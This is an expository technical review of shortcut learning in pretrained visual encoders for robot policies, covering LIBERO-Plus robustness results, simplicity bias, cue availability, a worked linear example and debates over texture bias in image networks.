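# Shortcut learning and appearance bias in pretrained visual encoders for robot policies

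## What a shortcut is and how a pretrained encoder serves a robot policy

A robot policy is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings into motor commands. Collecting demonstrations on robots takes a lot of labour, so many research groups use a pretrained visual encoder for the image-processing part of the policy. This is a network that has already learned from many photographs or videos to convert images into feature vectors, and the groups train the rest of the policy on its output. Such policies often succeed in the conditions they were trained in but fail when the tablecloth, lighting or camera position changes.

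In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on only two tasks with a real arm. Every demonstration of "place tissue bag into the plate" came from the left camera and every demonstration of "place snack bag into the plate" from the right, with both bags on the table throughout. When they paired one camera's view with the other camera's instruction, the policy ignored the instruction and carried out the task demonstrated from that view.

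The camera view was a shortcut: a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so that relying on it fails once the correlation breaks. Xing and colleagues put this formally. Let $x$ be what the policy observes and $y$ the right action. Many factors together produce $x$, among them the instruction, the position of the target, the lighting and the pose of the camera. Call $u$ the factors that causally influence the right action and $v$ all the others, so that $x = g(u, v)$ and

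$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid u).$$

A learned policy $\pi_\theta$ relies on a shortcut when its output still varies with $v$, that is, when $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(y \mid u)$. It has the opportunity whenever the two groups of factors are correlated in training:

$$p_{\text{train}}(u, v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\, p_{\text{train}}(v).$$

In the two-bag example, $u$ is the instruction and $v$ is the camera, and the training data contain only two of the four possible pairings. A rule based on the camera and one based on the instruction pick the same bag in all forty demonstrations. Only the missing pairings could distinguish the rules, so more demonstrations of the same two would not help. The correlation makes it possible for the policy to learn the shortcut but does not guarantee that it will.

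The camera's pose is irrelevant to where in the room the gripper should go, but it affects where the bag appears in the image, so a policy that locates objects from pixels has to account for it. A policy may fail after a camera move because it had been using the view to select the task, or because it cannot work out positions from an unfamiliar angle. Only the first failure comes from a shortcut in the sense above. A drop in success under changed conditions is therefore evidence of a shortcut only once the other explanations have been ruled out.

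Shortcuts also differ from ordinary overfitting, because an overfitted rule fails on new samples from the training distribution, whereas a shortcut still works on them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same placement but performs at chance when the placement changes, because it learned location instead of shape. For robots, the corresponding distinction is between in-distribution success, measured under training conditions, and out-of-distribution success, measured after some of those conditions change.

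### From camera image to action

A policy's encoder converts each camera image into feature vectors, often one for each small patch. A readout then pools these vectors or selects among them. The policy combines the result with the instruction and the joint readings, and an action head computes the command. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the simulated benchmark described below, uses a compact version of this design. An image network encodes each frame, a recurrent network or a transformer processes the sequence of frames, and the head outputs a probability distribution over gripper movements. The robot then samples a movement from that distribution.

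A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, so a language model sits between the visual encoder and the action. OpenVLA, as described in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), runs every image through two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, joins their features, and passes them through a small projection network into a language model with seven billion parameters. The language model outputs the action as a series of tokens, with each dimension of movement divided into 256 bins.

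Most of the policies discussed here learn by behaviour cloning, which means that training pushes them to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. For a task $T$ with demonstrations $D$, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};\, T),\, a_t\big)\Big],$$

where $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for the difference, such as the negative log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues average this over all the tasks. The loss compares actions with actions and contains no term for the features that led to them, so in the two-bag data a policy that follows the camera can reach the same loss as one that follows the instruction.

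### What pretraining puts into the features

The cues available to the readout depend first on how the encoder was trained. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, argue that the pretraining objective has a lasting effect on the features, and commonly used encoders fall into a few families by objective.

The oldest method of pretraining an encoder is supervised classification, in which a network learns to assign each photograph one of a fixed set of labels. Its builders then discard the last layer and keep the features beneath it. Image-text contrast, which CLIP and SigLIP use, replaces the labels with captions. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Zhang and Deng note that captions rarely mention exact pose, contact or metric layout, so this objective does not require the encoder to represent geometry.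 Most VLAs use these encoders anyway because they were built from vision-language models that already contained them.

Self-distillation, used in the DINO family, needs no text. A student network learns to match the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from a differently cropped or recoloured version of the same image. Masked reconstruction, as in MAE (masked autoencoder), hides patches of an image and trains the network to predict the missing pixels, so colour and texture are part of the training target.

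Three encoders made for robots apply these ideas mainly to video of people handling objects. R3M learns similar features for frames that are close in time and learns to match videos with their descriptions. VIP learns features in which the distance to an image of the goal measures progress on the task, and MVP applies masked reconstruction to single frames. V-JEPA hides parts of a video and predicts their feature vectors instead of their pixels, which is called latent prediction.

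### Freezing the encoder or fine-tuning it

The encoder's weights can be frozen or fine-tuned during policy training. If they are frozen, the policy can only select and recombine what pretraining put into the features. Fine-tuning lets the behaviour cloning loss change the encoder too, so the features can adapt to grippers and tabletops. But the features are then also shaped by the narrow demonstrations that link a camera to a task. OpenVLA fine-tunes its encoders. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) freezes its encoder and trains only the modules that predict future features and actions, which hold about 0.6 billion of the 0.9 billion parameters.

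Experiments support both freezing and fine-tuning the encoder. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing the vision encoder of three VLAs cut their success on the simulated benchmark Simpler by 21 to 42 percentage points. The paper suggests this is because the encoders' pretraining images look too little like robot scenes. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, agents with fully fine-tuned encoders failed when the table had a new texture, while those with frozen or partly fine-tuned encoders kept a high return. These agents learned from reward rather than demonstrations, so the result applies to behaviour cloning only by analogy. But it is consistent with *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025), which reports that plain fine-tuning on actions degrades the visual representations that a VLA inherits.

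Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. An encoder can be too poorly matched to robot scenes to perform well overall and still lose less when a texture changes. But this does not explain the whole disagreement, because *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) finds that frozen features are more fragile. It trains a probe, a small model that predicts the robot's action from the features, and scores it by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the mean. With frozen V-JEPA 2 features, the score fell from 0.40 to −4.66 under the worst perturbation. After the encoder was fine-tuned to infer the action that links one moment to the next, the score fell only from 0.84 to 0.56. A probe does not control a robot, but the result suggests that the fine-tuning objective matters as much as the decision to fine-tune. *MAPS*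 (2025) finds that freezing the vision encoder generally helped VLAs, but some choices of which modules to freeze improved one benchmark and harmed another.

One compromise is to keep both versions. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) duplicates the encoder $\phi$, freezes one copy, trains the other, and joins their outputs for each observation $o_t$:

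$$z_t = [\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o_t) \parallel \phi_{\text{train}}(o_t)].$$

The policy then has access to the original features even if the trainable copy drifts, but the behaviour cloning loss still determines whether it uses them.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from two linked benchmarks. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study robots that learn one task after another. It contains 130 simulated tasks, each with an instruction and fifty demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. Work on VLAs mostly uses forty of these tasks, in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies the target bowl's position, the Object suite varies which item the robot must pick up, the Goal suite varies what it must do with a fixed set of objects, and the Long suite combines several steps in each task. Test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so high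 scores reflect in-distribution performance. Several policies that Fei and colleagues examined succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

LIBERO-Plus takes the same forty tasks and shifts one thing at a time, along seven axes.

| Axis | What changes | Kind of change | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | colour, direction and highlights of the light; shadows on or off | appearance | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the room and of the work surface | appearance | 1,076 |
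| Sensor noise | motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog, distortion as through glass | image quality | 1,601 |
| Camera | distance, position around the scene, orientation | geometry of the view | 1,599 |
| Layout | extra objects; target moved or turned | clutter and geometry | 1,525 |
| Robot | starting angles of the arm's joints | robot state | 1,550 |
| Language | instruction reworded by a language model | language | 1,537 |

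Only the light and background changes alter appearance (colour, texture, lighting and surroundings) without moving anything. Sensor noise is a borderline case, because blur removes fine texture but also softens the edges that show where objects are. Light and background account for 2,218 of the 10,030 tasks, or 22 per cent. The usual headline figure is the success rate over all tasks, so more than three quarters of the tasks behind it test other changes.

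Scores published by Fei and colleagues show that a policy with a higher overall score can be less robust to changes in appearance. π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that compresses its actions into tokens, scores 61.6 per cent overall against 53.6 for π0. Yet π0 does better under changed light (85.0 against 73.2), changed backgrounds (81.4 against 73.2) and sensor noise. π0-FAST's lead comes from the camera axis, where it scores 65.1 per cent and π0 only 13.8. Weighted by the number of tasks, that difference contributes 8.2 points, slightly more than the gap between the overall scores.

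Newer results show the same pattern. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, a policy that learns to predict future visual states as well as actions. It reports an average of 87.8 per cent, the best in its comparison, but two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, score higher on backgrounds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies one training method to two pretrained backbones and compares each with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. The gain was largest under camera and noise shifts with Ovis-U1, and under changes to the robot's starting state with Wan. Wan improved on every axis except background.

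The mix of tasks also reflects what was hard for policies in 2025. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks, 2,000 for each axis, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and then balanced the rest. The light and background axes kept the fewest tasks, probably because the baselines handled these changes comparatively well. *RoboSeed* (2026) cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so a lower score on one axis than on another does not reveal a cause. Scores also depend on training data. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on about 20,000 trajectories with shifts of the same general kinds, its camera score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Such a score measures something different from the score of a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

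A policy can score well on the light axis without a robust encoder, because many policies have a second camera on the wrist, which lighting changes affect less. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of their tasks using only the wrist view. Scores on the language axis can also mislead. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, tolerates rewording well, but on the Object suite its success hardly changed even when the instruction was blank. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success dropped to almost nothing, and in nearly all the runs they inspected the policy went for the original object.

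## Why trained networks settle on easy cues

According to Geirhos and colleagues, for a network to learn a shortcut, as the policy in the two-bag experiment did, the data must contain one and the training procedure must favour it over the intended rule. Photographs contain many shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass can label most cows correctly. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, for example from a metal token in the image, and relied on differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset larger rarely removes such correlations.

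Whether a network learns the shortcut depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some rules easier for it to learn than others. In the example from Geirhos and colleagues, the moons are smaller than the stars, so the number of white pixels also distinguishes them, but the fully connected network used location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used that rule. Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, training data, loss and optimiser as sources of inductive bias. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does little to make a network learn more once it has found one simple predictor. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from batches of examples, tends towards simple functions, and large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share.

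"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" calls the tendency of networks to settle on easy cues the "Principle of Least Effort", a term from linguistics. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a cue is easy is that networks pick it. The experiments below avoid this by fixing the difficulty of each cue before training or by measuring it in an untrained network.

### Simplicity bias

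Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that cue alone. Their simplest cue is linear: a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold is enough. In a harder cue, called a 5-slab, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces. They trained several kinds of network on examples that combined one linear cue with many slab cues, where every cue predicted the label perfectly.

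To find out which cues a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab cues together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one linear cue. Yet networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab cues.

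Each picture in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures classified them perfectly using only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their accuracy, even though one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

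Simplicity bias can also lower in-distribution accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear cue so that it could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels, while a set of 7-slab cues still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the linear cue and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. On their datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on adversarially altered inputs made the networks use the complex cues.

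These datasets contain an unusually clean contrast between simple and complex cues. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such studies rely on partly artificial data because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. There is also some dispute about how completely the networks ignore the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the networks as their most important features, and finds that by this measure the networks do respond to the CIFAR half. The two findings are compatible if a network represents the photograph but its output does not depend on it. This difference would matter for a pretrained encoder, because a new readout could then recover a cue that the original output did not use.

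### Predictivity and availability

Shah and colleagues showed that a network can rely on a simple cue over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied the simple cue's reliability to find where networks switch from one cue to the other. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard cue that required an exclusive-or (XOR), which checks whether two bits differ. The hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied on the hard cue when the easy one was nearly uninformative, but it already relied more on the easy cue when that cue matched the label 80 per cent of the time.

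A second experiment used generated images of shapes with different textures and colours, in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, strongly represented one property at the expense of the other. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, although texture is often described as the typical shortcut in photographs. The order matched how well a linear probe could read each property from the untrained networks, so the preference was predictable before training. Training sometimes left the less favoured property harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

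Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two quantities at work here. Predictivity is the probability that a cue $z_i$ indicates the right label, $\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i))$. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input. They control availability through amplification, which multiplies the size of the cue in the input or repeats it, and through nesting, which passes the cue through random nonlinear layers so that the network has to undo them. Since two correlated cues can both be worth using, they measure the bias against a statistically optimal classifier:

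$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Networks were clearly biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 when it was amplified 64 times relative to a true cue with a predictivity of 0.9, and deeper networks were more biased. In images where the two cues were the colour of a circle and the colour of a square, ResNet-18 likewise relied more on the colour of the shape that covered more pixels, even when that colour was the less reliable cue.

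They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the type of bird. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those pictures rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. A robot's camera image often has a similar layout, with a small target surrounded by a large area of table and room, so the surroundings have an advantage in availability regardless of how predictive they are.

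### A worked example with two cues

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how the size of a cue and its correlation with the label interact. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, the true cue $u = y$, and the shortcut $v = 3y$. The model predicts $f = w_u u + w_v v$, and gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimises half the mean squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w_u u + w_v v - y)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_u + 3w_v - 1)^2.$$

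Every pair of weights with $w_u + 3w_v = 1$ fits the data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the true cue and (0, 1/3) uses only the shortcut. The gradient determines which pair training reaches:

$$\nabla L = (w_u + 3w_v - 1)\,(1,\, 3).$$

Each step therefore changes $w_v$ three times as much as $w_u$, so the weights $(w_u, w_v)$ always have the form $(c, 3c)$. The loss reaches zero when $c + 9c = 1$, which gives $c = 0.1$ and weights of $(0.1, 0.3)$. The shortcut then supplies 0.9 of the output and the true cue 0.1. If the shortcut reverses at test time, so that $v = -3y$, the output for $y = 1$ is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which has the wrong sign.

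Now suppose that a different encoder represents the same shortcut more weakly, as $v = 0.5y$. The weights become (0.8, 0.4), and after the reversal the output for $y = 1$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which is right. The training examples are the same as before and the correlation is still perfect, but the model now survives the reversal. For a shortcut of any size $s$, where $v = sy$, the weights and the output after reversal are

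$$(w_u, w_v) = \frac{(1,\, s)}{1 + s^2}, \qquad f_{\text{reversed}} = \frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2},$$

so the model fails whenever the shortcut is larger than the true cue. Repetition has the same effect as size. Nine separate copies of a cue equal to $y$ would together contribute 0.9 of the output, just like the single cue $v = 3y$. This is why a background spread over many image patches can dominate even if no single patch stands out.

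The data can change the outcome too. Return to $v = 3y$, but reverse the shortcut in 10 per cent of the training examples. Only the weights (1, 0) now fit every example, so the exact solution uses the true cue alone. How quickly gradient descent gets there depends on the matrix of average products of the inputs. Since $\mathbb{E}[uv] = 3(0.9 - 0.1) = 2.4$, this matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{fast}} \approx 9.66, \quad \lambda_{\text{slow}} \approx 0.34.$$

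The error shrinks independently along each eigenvector of the matrix, at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. The fast direction is about (0.27, 0.96), so it consists mostly of the shortcut. The slow direction, about (0.96, −0.27), raises the weight on the true cue and lowers the weight on the shortcut, and the model learns it about 29 times more slowly.

With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives the weights (0.1, 0.24) and cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.29. The model then classifies the ordinary 90 per cent of examples correctly, but it gets all the reversed ones wrong until the sixteenth step. If just 1 per cent of the examples were reversed, learning along the slow direction would be about 279 times slower than along the fast one.

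| Shortcut in training | Weights $(w_u, w_v)$ | Output for $y = 1$, shortcut as usual | Output for $y = 1$, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 3y$ | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| $v = y$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| $v = 0.5y$ | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0.6 |
| $v = 3y$, reversed in 10%, after one step | (0.1, 0.24) | 0.82 | −0.62 |
| $v = 3y$, reversed in 10%, fully trained | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends on both the scale of the cue in the features and the correlations in the data. Changing the encoder can correct a policy trained on flawed data, and adding counterexamples to the data can correct a policy whose encoder exaggerates the wrong cue, if training continues long enough. The two influences are harder to separate in practice than in the table. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability increased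 with its correlation with the true label.

### What the linear example cannot show

The example gives the model both cues as clean numbers. In a real image, a network has to compute an object's position from many pixels, and a linear model cannot compute an XOR at all. The example can therefore represent differences in scale but not differences in complexity, which Shah and colleagues studied in their experiments.

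It also misrepresents where the bias towards large cues comes from. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased and that adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias. The worked example differs because the cues in its first three rows agree perfectly, so many solutions fit, and the scale of the cues determines which one gradient descent reaches. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each cue has its own noise, so there is one best linear rule, and enlarging a cue only shrinks the weight it needs.

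For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, they derive an approximate result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of cue $i$ and $\mu_i$ a quantity that rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1^2 \mu_1^2 > a_2^2 \mu_2^2.$$

A network can rely on a less predictive cue if that cue is available enough, and between two equally predictive cues it relies more on the more available one. This bias can occur even when the cues sometimes disagree in training.

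If the data contain counterexamples, a linear model trained on squared error always learns the true cue eventually, but a nonlinear network may not do so within any realistic amount of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose inputs are $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The true label is an XOR of the first two numbers, so it depends on whether they differ. The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

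Both cues start growing at a similar proportional rate, but the shortcut gets an initial push about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. The network soon classifies most examples confidently using the shortcut alone. The logistic loss then produces very small gradients on those examples, which slows the true cue's growth exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that agree with the shortcut and zero on the counterexamples, even after enough training for the network to have learned the XOR had the shortcut been absent.

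The proof assumes that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, so it does not cover a fixed share such as 10 per cent. In a simulated run with 100 inputs and 10 per cent counterexamples, the true cue still stayed suppressed. In runs with a larger share, the network learned the XOR in a separate group of neurons but never fully unlearned the shortcut, whereas in the linear example the weight on the shortcut falls to zero.

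For a simplified version with one neuron, they calculate that the true cue grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This gives about 0.40 with 10 per cent counterexamples, 0.09 with 1 per cent and 0.014 with 0.1 per cent. Even in this favourable case, learning is very slow when counterexamples are rare.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of what happens after a network has mastered the shortcut. Examples that agree with the shortcut then contribute little to the gradient, so counterexamples make up more of it, which can overcome the simplicity bias in sufficiently capable models. Small gradients on most examples can therefore either stall learning of the true cue or help the network learn it from the counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the outcome depends in large part on the share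 of counterexamples.

### How much data a network needs to leave the shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict the amount of data at which a network switches cues. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus $D(p)$ extra bits for each of the $N$ examples because its predictions are imperfect:

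$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

A shortcut is cheap to describe but makes more errors than the robust rule. The two costs are equal at

$$N^{*} = \frac{L(p_{\text{robust}}) - L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(p_{\text{shortcut}}) - D(p_{\text{robust}})},$$

and above that number of examples the robust rule gives the shorter description. For the two-bag demonstrations the denominator is zero, so the theory predicts no switch at any $N$.

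Marty and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. To estimate the cost of each rule, they trained networks on versions of the data in which only one cue was informative. They then trained other networks on the full data at many values of $N$ and shuffled each cue in turn to see which one the networks relied on. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only rules that use a single kind of cue.

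In another version of the task, more data eventually made the networks less robust. Marty and colleagues added a watermark to one edge of each image, chosen from a bank of patterns that differed between the environments used to generate the data. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, and switched to the watermark when they had more, which doesn't help in a new environment. Simplicity bias can therefore also protect a network when the unreliable cue is the more complicated one.

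These networks started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining on varied data makes robust rules shorter to describe, because the network has already learned part of what they require, so it could learn them from fewer examples. Pretraining could also make robust rules harder to learn, since Hermann and Lampinen found that training on one task partly suppresses properties the task does not need. They suggest this may explain why the benefits of pretraining vary.

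## Whether image models are biased towards texture

If an encoder identifies a mug more by its glaze than by its outline, a policy that uses the encoder may fail when the lighting or the mug's finish changes. The claim that image networks favour texture rests largely on 2018 experiments with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Later work found that the size of the bias depends heavily on how researchers train the network and measure the bias.

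### The cue-conflict experiment

A network can recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph by its outline or its fur, and a correct answer does not show which it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture came from different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, from 16 everyday categories. They used only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly.

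To combine an object with a texture, they used style transfer. This method adjusts an image until its features in a trained network match those of the object photograph, while the correlations between features match those of the texture image. For two feature channels $F_i$ and $F_j$, the correlation is a sum over all positions $p$ in the image:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\, F_j(p).$$

The sum records which patterns occur together but not where, so the new image has the object's layout and the texture's surface.

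People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

The shape-bias score is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, out of those that match either its shape or its texture. A network that scores below 50 per cent has a texture bias. People, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, scored 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. People showed a substantial shape bias even when told to ignore the shape and pick the category of the texture.

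Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks could classify ImageNet images without learning shape. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. To check that local texture was no longer enough, they trained networks that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These networks had the right class among their top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet images, but for only 10.0 per cent of the stylised images. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the architecture could rely on shape.

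Adding stylised images to the ordinary training set also made the network more robust to corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Its error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 such corruptions, fell from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had a strong shape bias, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network. It did better on noise but much worse on some kinds of blur. The gain may therefore come more from the greater variety of the combined training set than from shape bias.

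### What in the training produces the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether texture is easier for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to do so. This agrees with the preference for shape over texture that Hermann and Lampinen found in their generated images, and suggests that the bias comes from training on ImageNet.

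Data augmentation, the random changes made to training images, had by far the largest effect. Standard training crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such a crop often cuts off the object's outline but leaves its texture. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Combining colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent without any stylised images, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

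The training objective and the architecture both had small effects on shape bias. Replacing convolution with attention lowered it only from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0 per cent, against 21.9 for ordinary training on labels. But training on labels with SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4 per cent, so the augmentations probably account for the difference. A comparison of two pretraining objectives is therefore hard to interpret unless both use the same augmentations.

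### Objections to the conflicting images

Researchers still use the cue-conflict test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists texture bias among the known failures of image networks and tests for it with conflicting and stylised images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the difference between networks and people.

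The texture cues used by Geirhos and colleagues contain more than texture, because style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of local shape, such as parts of contours. The source images add more shape, because for many manufactured objects they show the same object repeated many times. The texture for "bottle" is a picture of many bottles, so a network that classifies the resulting image as "bottle" may be responding to small bottle outlines.

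Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from the whole image, so it gets more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. In the terms of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, the test makes texture more available. A control experiment in the original study supports this objection. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white. The researchers cautioned, however, that these images separate shape from texture less clearly.

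The human score may also be too high. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which could have led them to match outlines when unsure. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but they showed people images with one cue weakened rather than two cues in conflict, so we cannot tell from their results how much the icons contributed to the original 95.9 per cent.

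### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. Their main measure is

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue weakened}}{\text{accuracy on the original images}}.$$

A bilateral filter weakens texture by smoothing fine detail while mostly preserving strong edges. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches weakens global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape. Converting the image to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives relative accuracy in per cent.

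| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after texture smoothing but only 28 per cent after the finer patch shuffle. A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should lose much of its accuracy to smoothing and little to shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape. People also lost the most accuracy under the finer shuffle, but their loss was much smaller.

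A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and regularisation and a longer schedule raised ResNet-50's score without local shape to 62 per cent, so the weakness is not inherent in the architecture. Not every newer network improved, however, and EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent. CLIP came closest to people overall, which the researchers attribute to its training on captions. But CLIP also learned from different data, and DeiT, a transformer trained without captions, reached 73 per cent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

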